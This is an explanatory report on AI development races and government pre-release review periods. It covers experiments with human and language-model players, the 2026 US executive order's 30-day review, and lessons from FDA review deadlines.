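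### What equilibrium theory predicts

If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, both patterns are equilibria when the maximum risk is between 0.515 and 0.921. Below that range only unsafe play is an equilibrium, and above it only safe play is. The 10 percent treatment is below the range, and the 60 and 90 percent treatments are inside it.

The treatments with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent have the same equilibria, but safe play requires much less trust at 90 percent. To play safe, a player must believe there is at least a 3 percent chance that its rival will too, compared with 68 percent in the 60 percent treatment. A player who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe would therefore play unsafe at 60 percent and safe at 90 percent.

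Real participants could also react to each other, so the researchers added two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these strategies included, always playing safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments, because a player facing an always-safe rival can be unsafe once and stay half a step ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, being unsafe once carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

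With all four strategies available, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium at 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and copy each other, so both stay safe. This is partly because the loser bears no risk. A player who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, with 16.6 units after nine rounds. If that player had been unsafe from the start, it would have tied and could expect only 6.8 units.

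There is therefore a reason to expect much safer play at 90 percent than at 60 percent, whether or not players can copy each other.

### How people played

Leaving out the first round, participants chose unsafe an average of 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent. Instead, people played very slightly less safely at 90 percent, by 0.03 standard deviations.

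The gap between the 10 percent treatment and the other two was about a third of a standard deviation and narrowly reached statistical significance. But the researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of its participants, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment and 43 percent in the 90 percent treatment. The gap is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, and account for partners' influence on each other. So the experiment provides only weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

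Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles before the race, didn't predict how often they played unsafe either. The gambles ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after a safe move by the rival would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. This fits models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms hold back only while their rivals do.

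The size of the effect depends on the method. In the paper's main analysis, the odds for a player who had just been safe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had been unsafe. In the regression the researchers planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure is 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. The researchers warn that these are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

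The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just played unsafely, those ahead were somewhat more likely to do so again. A simpler regression that averages over these cases also links being ahead with slightly more unsafe play, perhaps because players get ahead by making unsafe choices.

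The idea that trailing players take more risks is still plausible. It agrees with the one-shot models with private capability, in which weaker developers neglect safety, and with earlier tournament experiments that the paper reviews. But the researchers found the effects of position and of the rival's choices only after their planned predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

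### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. People had played unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The models' rates over those rounds were 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

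The next table shows, to the nearest percent, how often people and five of the models played unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round. The last row gives the predictions of an evolutionary model in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
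| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The three Gemini models played safe more often as the risk rose, but each played unsafe more than half the time even at 90 percent risk. Neither OpenAI model showed a consistent response. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory at the two extremes, since it almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest.

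The people varied much more than the copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and the human participants showed all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano players followed one of three.

A model can also match people's average while behaving differently. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was little help in predicting what it would play next. For people, the rival's last move was the most useful of the five facts that Pham and colleagues gave to a prediction program. But the program scored only 54 percent at predicting people's moves, on a measure where guessing scores 50, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

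Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of adding competitors, because the payoffs per round also change with the number of players. When everyone is safe, each player earns 1 per round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 per round in a five-player race. The researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

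None of this is evidence about how AI companies behave. A researcher could get almost any level of recklessness by choosing a different model or changing the instructions. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-loving rather than risk-averse, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, the human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

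It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 percent. Changing the story around the game altered Qwen's choices when the letter P stood for safe and Q for unsafe, but not when the letters were swapped. The game also leaves out the shareholders, staff and regulators that a company's board has to consider. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

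### A race with hidden costs

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) tested a race in which players did have private information. The details below come from their 2008 working paper.

Seventy-two students at the University of California, Santa Cruz played in groups of three, with new groups every round. Each student watched the value of an investment on a screen. The value started at 50 and rose or fell by 3 percent five times a second. It tended to rise, but the chance to invest could vanish at any moment. Each student had a cost of investing between 50 and 80, which the computer drew at random and did not show to the others. The first to invest earned the value at that moment minus their cost, and the other two earned nothing. Nobody learned whether a rival had already invested until the round was over.

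In one version of the experiment, a student with no rivals should wait until the opportunity's value is 50 percent above its cost. In another version, where the opportunity tended to last longer, the student should wait until the value is 80 percent above cost. A developer deciding when to release a model faces a similar trade-off.

Competition should shrink that margin a great deal. The equilibrium has a simple approximate formula if we ignore the chance that the opportunity vanishes. Let *V*(*C*) be the value at which a student with cost *C* invests. A student who instead waits for the value that suits a cost of *m* earns *V*(*m*) − *C* if both rivals have costs above *m*, which has probability ((80 − *m*)/30)². In equilibrium this expected payoff must be highest at *m* = *C*, so

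(80 − *C*)*V*′(*C*) = 2(*V*(*C*) − *C*).

A student with a cost of 80 can't expect any profit, so *V*(80) = 80, and the solution is

*V*(*C*) = (2*C* + 80)/3.

A student with a cost of 65 should therefore invest at 70. The same student with no competitors would wait for 97.5 or 117, depending on the version. The exact equilibrium values are slightly lower than those from the formula.

The students behaved much as the theory predicts. In groups of three, they invested at a median value of about 66 or 67, compared with about 80 and 87 when they played alone. The difference between the two versions affected students playing alone but had no detectable effect on the groups, as the theory also predicts. The student with the lowest cost invested first about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost did so less than 5 percent of the time.

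The finer predictions were less accurate. In theory, a student's margin over cost should fall by about 1 point for every 3 points of extra cost. The students seemed to add roughly the same margin whatever their cost, although the results look closer to the theory if the analysis gives more weight to cases with more money at stake. Adding a constant margin would have lost them less than 25 cents over a whole session.

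Practice also led students to reduce their margins and invest earlier. Judging by the rounds with the most complete data, they began with margins of about 7 or 8 points and cut them by 0.1 or 0.2 points per round over 25 rounds.

This is the best support here for the idea that people rush when they can't see their rivals' costs or moves, but the conditions favoured the theory. The researchers announced the range of costs to everyone, so the students had the common prior that the theory assumes. After each round, the students also saw their rivals' costs and when those rivals had tried to invest. AI developers release major models much less often, and they may never learn what a month of delay would have cost a rival. Investing early in the experiment also didn't put anyone else in danger.

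Sometimes each firm instead wants the other to move first, as in Choi and colleagues' cases of too little early entry. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, studied a related game in which firms in an overcrowded market each hope the other will leave. In 3,800 contests, inefficient firms tended to leave first, and behavior was at times surprisingly close to the theory's exact predictions. The two experiments suggest that people can learn to play timing games reasonably well when they know the rules and get plenty of practice.

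### Public and private information

According to the theory of global games, slight private uncertainty about payoffs makes joint testing harder to reach in the testing game by raising the cutoff for *r*, the net expected loss from shipping, from −1 to 1.

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) looked for such a difference in the laboratory. Players in a coordination game had common information about the payoffs in some sessions and private information in others. The two kinds of session differed only slightly.

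Players with common information switched from one action to the other at a definite threshold, which lay some way from the global-games cutoff, toward the equilibrium that pays everyone best. With private information, the threshold was closer to the cutoff. When Heinemann and colleagues changed the payoffs, behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts. Outcomes were about equally predictable with common and private information, even though the theory allows several equilibria when information is common.

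If developers in the testing game behaved like these players, making *r* public would lower their cutoff somewhat from about 1, but not all the way to −1. Publishing facts about risk would help them coordinate on testing, though by less than the contrast between one equilibrium and several suggests. The players' response to payoffs matters more for a review agreement. It supports the direction of the earlier calculation, in which a longer window discourages testing unless the penalty for early release also rises, but it can't support the amounts, which were invented.

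### Testing a review window

Role-playing games come closer to real decisions than any of these experiments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes several years of running Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as the leaders of AI companies and governments. The facilitators noticed that as players learned more about AI risk, the games focused more on the difficulties of racing and coordination. But many players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and the facilitators doubted that confident players were necessarily accurate. A game like this can show negotiators problems they had not thought of, but it can't isolate the effect of a single rule.

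None of these experiments includes an agreed review period, and no published experiment seems to vary the length of one. Researchers could adapt the race game to do this by hiding each player's safety choices from the other and barring both from claiming the prize for a set number of rounds. Players could use those rounds either to reduce their risk or to work on their next product. The number of rounds would vary between pairs.

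Such an experiment would need many participants because people's choices vary so much. Suppose two window lengths differed in their effect as much as the 10 and 60 percent treatments did, by about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 135 people for each length, and probably more because partners influence each other. The experiment would still measure the window in rounds of a game where each decision takes at most two minutes, and converting rounds into weeks would require data on how long real testing takes.

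## Review periods in practice

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set a period of up to 30 days for government review of new AI models. An earlier draft had 90 days, and some companies wanted about 14. None of the published accounts mentions a calculation behind any of these figures.

### What the American order provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can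 use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous in another way, such as by helping people make biological weapons, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The order rules out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A developer that never hands its model over, or hands it over on Monday and releases it on Thursday, breaks no rule. This makes the American window quite different from the one in the models:

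| | Window in the models | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Fixed | At most 30 days |
| What comes after it | Public release | Release to trusted partners |
| Who takes part | Every developer, or a known group | Volunteers whose models pass a secret threshold |
| Early release | Forbidden or penalised | Allowed |

The 30 days limit how long the government's review can take but set no minimum for the developer. If the developer submits its model while its own staff are still testing it, the review need not delay the release.

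The order also creates a second period, of unspecified length, in which only the trusted partners have the model. This period resembles the head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues studied.

The order does not specify which version of a model the developer must hand over, or whether the developer can keep changing it during the review. It also leaves the developer free to train its next model in the meantime. The agencies may have settled these points in the framework, but they have not published it.

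### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Gizmodo printed the unsigned draft in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft has the same ban on mandatory licensing and almost the same clause on government access, but with 90 days instead of 30. Some accounts made the draft sound stricter than it was. SiliconANGLE (2026), for example, described a review of "at least 90 days", where the draft has "up to" 90 days.

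*White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that some of the AI companies involved preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, while the draft was under discussion. National security officials had wanted 90 days, according to *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (Tech Times, 2026). The period in the signed order was 30 days, which is 60 fewer than the officials had wanted and 16 more than the 14-day example.

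One argument for more time was that the government wanted to do more of the testing itself. In the CyberScoop article *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said earlier evaluations had involved a lot of "hand holding", with companies explaining what they expected their models to do. Agencies now felt ready to test a model on their own. This is a reason to want more than a few days, but it doesn't favour 90 days over 60.

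Tech Times, citing Semafor, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each called Trump shortly before the planned signing and argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Sacks also warned that a voluntary review might become mandatory, according to Politico's reporting, which Gizmodo summarised. Trump told reporters that the order could have been a "blocker". Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that some chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

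OpenAI supported the 90-day draft, which may mean that delay would hurt it less than it would hurt Musk's or Zuckerberg's companies. Its support would then reveal something about the companies' types. But a company may also support a rule because it expects the rule to delay its rivals more, and a company that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate the harm from delay.

The formula for the best window can be used to estimate how far apart the two sides were. If testing removes 22 percent of the remaining risk each week, as in the earlier example, 61 percent of the risk is left after 14 days, 34 percent after 30 and 4 percent after 90. Suppose 90 days is best for someone who expects a certain loss from disaster. Then 30 days is best for someone who thinks that loss is 8.5 times smaller relative to the cost of delay, and 14 days is best for someone who thinks it is 15 times smaller. People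 could easily disagree by that much about a catastrophe that has never happened. They could also agree about the loss but disagree about how quickly testers find faults.

### A framework few people have read

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

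OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report summarised in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The rules for deciding which models are covered would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. On 4 August the White House met with companies to discuss the framework. An official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* had announced the meeting.

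In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) explained that smaller companies and developers of open-source models had mostly missed the August preview, and that the organisations argued secrecy favoured the biggest companies.

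Secrecy also keeps the terms from becoming common knowledge across the industry. A company that missed the August meeting may not know the terms, and the companies that attended know this, so they have less reason to expect it to comply. Publishing the framework would solve that problem. The government could still keep the benchmark questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

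The group Protect Democracy requested the government's records and sued to obtain them. It received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped American developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

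Two later developments could change who decides how long a review lasts. In October the White House launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body would know more than the government about what delay costs. It would also represent companies that gain from a short review, and some of the companies in the May talks had wanted only two weeks.

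According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has also announced that it will allow embedded evaluators in at least some form. Evaluators who follow a model throughout its development could do much of their work before any review period starts, so the number of days between handover and release would matter less.

### Delays the order did not provide for

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down access to Anthropic's Fable 5, as described in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The controls also covered the company's Mythos model. The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only agencies' actions under Section 3 and not their powers under other laws.

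OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it began on 26 June with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. These dates come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. It argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

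The government's request therefore delayed GPT-5.6 by about 12 days. Officials had learned about the model before the preview began, so the delay doesn't measure testing time. This was the first delay under the new policy with clear dates, and it came during trusted-partner access, after the 30-day review is supposed to end. The order sets no length for that access period.

A model of the window should account for the export controls. In the testing game with private estimates, a window discourages testing unless a penalty offsets this effect. The threat of losing market access might seem more than enough to do so.

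A penalty encourages testing only if testing helps a developer avoid it. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the framework was still seven weeks from completion, so Anthropic could not have protected itself by following it. If developers think the government might restrict their models whether or not they take part, the threat lowers the payoffs from both testing and shipping, so it has little effect on the choice between them. The threat might still encourage developers to stay on good terms with officials, as OpenAI's response suggests, but that wouldn't necessarily lead them to find more faults.

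### How long testers have had

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was testing models before the executive order. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives no minimum or typical length for an evaluation.

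A tested model can differ from the released one in its safeguards. Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards, or none, so its staff can see what the underlying model can do. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it can't show whether the safeguards on the public version work, which requires another test and more time.

The executive order gives CAISI no direct role. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and NIST's director takes part only as a channel for consulting the Commerce Department. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, so it would be a natural source of data on how long testing takes, but the order does not call for this data.

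*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025, *Financial Times*) reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to assess some new models, down from several months in the past. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One of them recalled that they discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

If that recollection is right, a 30-day review of GPT-4 would have missed those capabilities. Testers now have better tools and more experience, so they might find the same ones sooner. They also have more to look for, because newer models can work on their own for hours and use other software.

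Some of Criddle's sources also complained that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. A review agreement could settle such disputes by requiring the developer to hand over the final version and to restart part of the review after any significant change. This would give the developer a reason to leave small faults unfixed late in the review, so the agreement would need to exempt straightforward fixes.

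METR described another limitation in its 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It had tested the models in a relatively short time, with only simple software to help them carry out tasks step by step, and it expected that more effort would have improved their performance. Testers who run out of time may therefore underestimate what a model can do, and their report can look reassuring for that reason alone.

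These cases can't be used to estimate the average testing period, because journalists write about periods that seem too short and developers decide which details to publish. Length is also an imperfect measure of how much testing was done, since ten people with full access can do more in a week than two people with a restricted version can do in a month.

### Deadlines in drug approval

Limits on the reviewer's time have a longer history in medicine. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most applications by a deadline. The original targets were 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one. Like the much shorter 30-day period, these targets limit how long the regulator takes and do not force a company to do more testing.

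Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA drug approvals bunched in the last weeks before a review deadline. They then compared how many safety problems emerged, once patients were using the drugs, in those approved in the final two months before a deadline and those approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
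|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline as for other drugs. The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare. If, for example, 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, the rate for drugs approved just before the deadline would be about 10 percent, but any rate from 2.6 to 36 percent would fit the interval.

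The FDA disputed the study in the same journal later that year, and Carpenter and colleagues corrected errors in their data. The odds ratios in the table come from the original article, so they are not reliable enough to use in calculations. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. It also found signs that deadlines had shortened the last stage of discussion, when outside advisers would normally give their views.

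It is still hard to tell whether the deadline caused the problems. A drug with ambiguous results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches. Such drugs might have had more problems even without a deadline. Drugs approved soon after a deadline make a better comparison, because their reviews took at least as long. But reviewers may have let those deadlines pass because they had found something worrying.

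The bunching of decisions may be the more useful finding for AI, since it doesn't depend on the disputed safety data. A deadline influenced when reviewers decided, and a 30-day limit on access could similarly affect how testers work. Testers who know they will lose the model on day 30 may choose tests that finish by day 25 and leave out a slow investigation that might find a less obvious fault.

The comparison has limits. Unlike the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug, a government tester under the American order has no power to refuse approval of a model. If the tester needs more time and the developer says no, the release goes ahead. Drug companies also have to run clinical trials before they apply, so the FDA's review starts after most of the evidence has been collected. AI testers may have to produce much of their evidence during the review.

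### Which numbers could be measured

The window formula requires estimates of how fast testers find faults and of the losses from a disaster and from a week of delay. A model of a race also requires an estimate of the gain from releasing first. The loss from an unprecedented disaster will remain a guess, but agencies and companies could estimate the other quantities better than they do now.

The speed of testing is the easiest to measure. Testers could record when they found each serious fault and how many hours they had worked. Suppose a team working at a steady pace finds 20 serious faults in the first two weeks and 12 in the next two. If each week removes the same fraction of the remaining faults, as in the first window formula, the model started with 50 and still has 18. On the slower curve, where the easy faults go first, it started with 80 and still has 48.

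Two more weeks of testing wouldn't show which curve is right, because the first predicts about 7 new faults and the second about 8. By the end of week 12, the predicted totals would still be close, at 48 and 53. A regulator would therefore learn more about the right review length from a few long reviews, continued past the point where testing seemed worthwhile, than from many short ones.

Two teams working separately could also estimate how many faults they had both missed. Suppose a developer's staff find 20 faults and a government team finds 15, with 10 in common. The government team has found half of the developer's list. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method underestimates the total when some faults are hard for both teams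 to find, and those faults may matter most.

Delay costs are harder for outsiders to measure. In *AI #190*, thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. But a company whose new model is a week late still sells its old ones, so it loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought in. The company can estimate that loss from earlier launches, but it has little reason to share the estimate with a regulator unless a high figure would shorten the review.

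The events of June and July might help measure the first-mover advantage. The government took one company's models off the market on a known date and limited another's launch for about 12 days. Data on customers' model use before, during and after these interruptions could show how many switched to a rival and how many came back. If nearly all who switched came back, the first-mover advantage would be small, and so would the temptation to break a review agreement. The estimate would be rough, because customers may also have left Anthropic for fear that the government would intervene again.

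The government currently keeps the threshold for covered models classified, and developers can require it not to disclose what it learns from their models. These protections may be necessary, but they also prevent rivals from learning anything from a review about a developer's internal capability, information that would help them hold back together. For now, outsiders also can't tell how many developers have used the framework, how many of the 30 days they gave the government, or how many faults the testers found.

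Even complete records wouldn't show how long developers would have tested without a review. A company that gives the government 30 days might have tested for three months anyway. OpenAI's behaviour after June doesn't show this either, because the government had just shut down a rival's model. An agency could learn more by randomly assigning some models a 20-day review and others a 40-day review, then comparing the serious faults discovered after release. With only a handful of covered models a year, this would take a long time.
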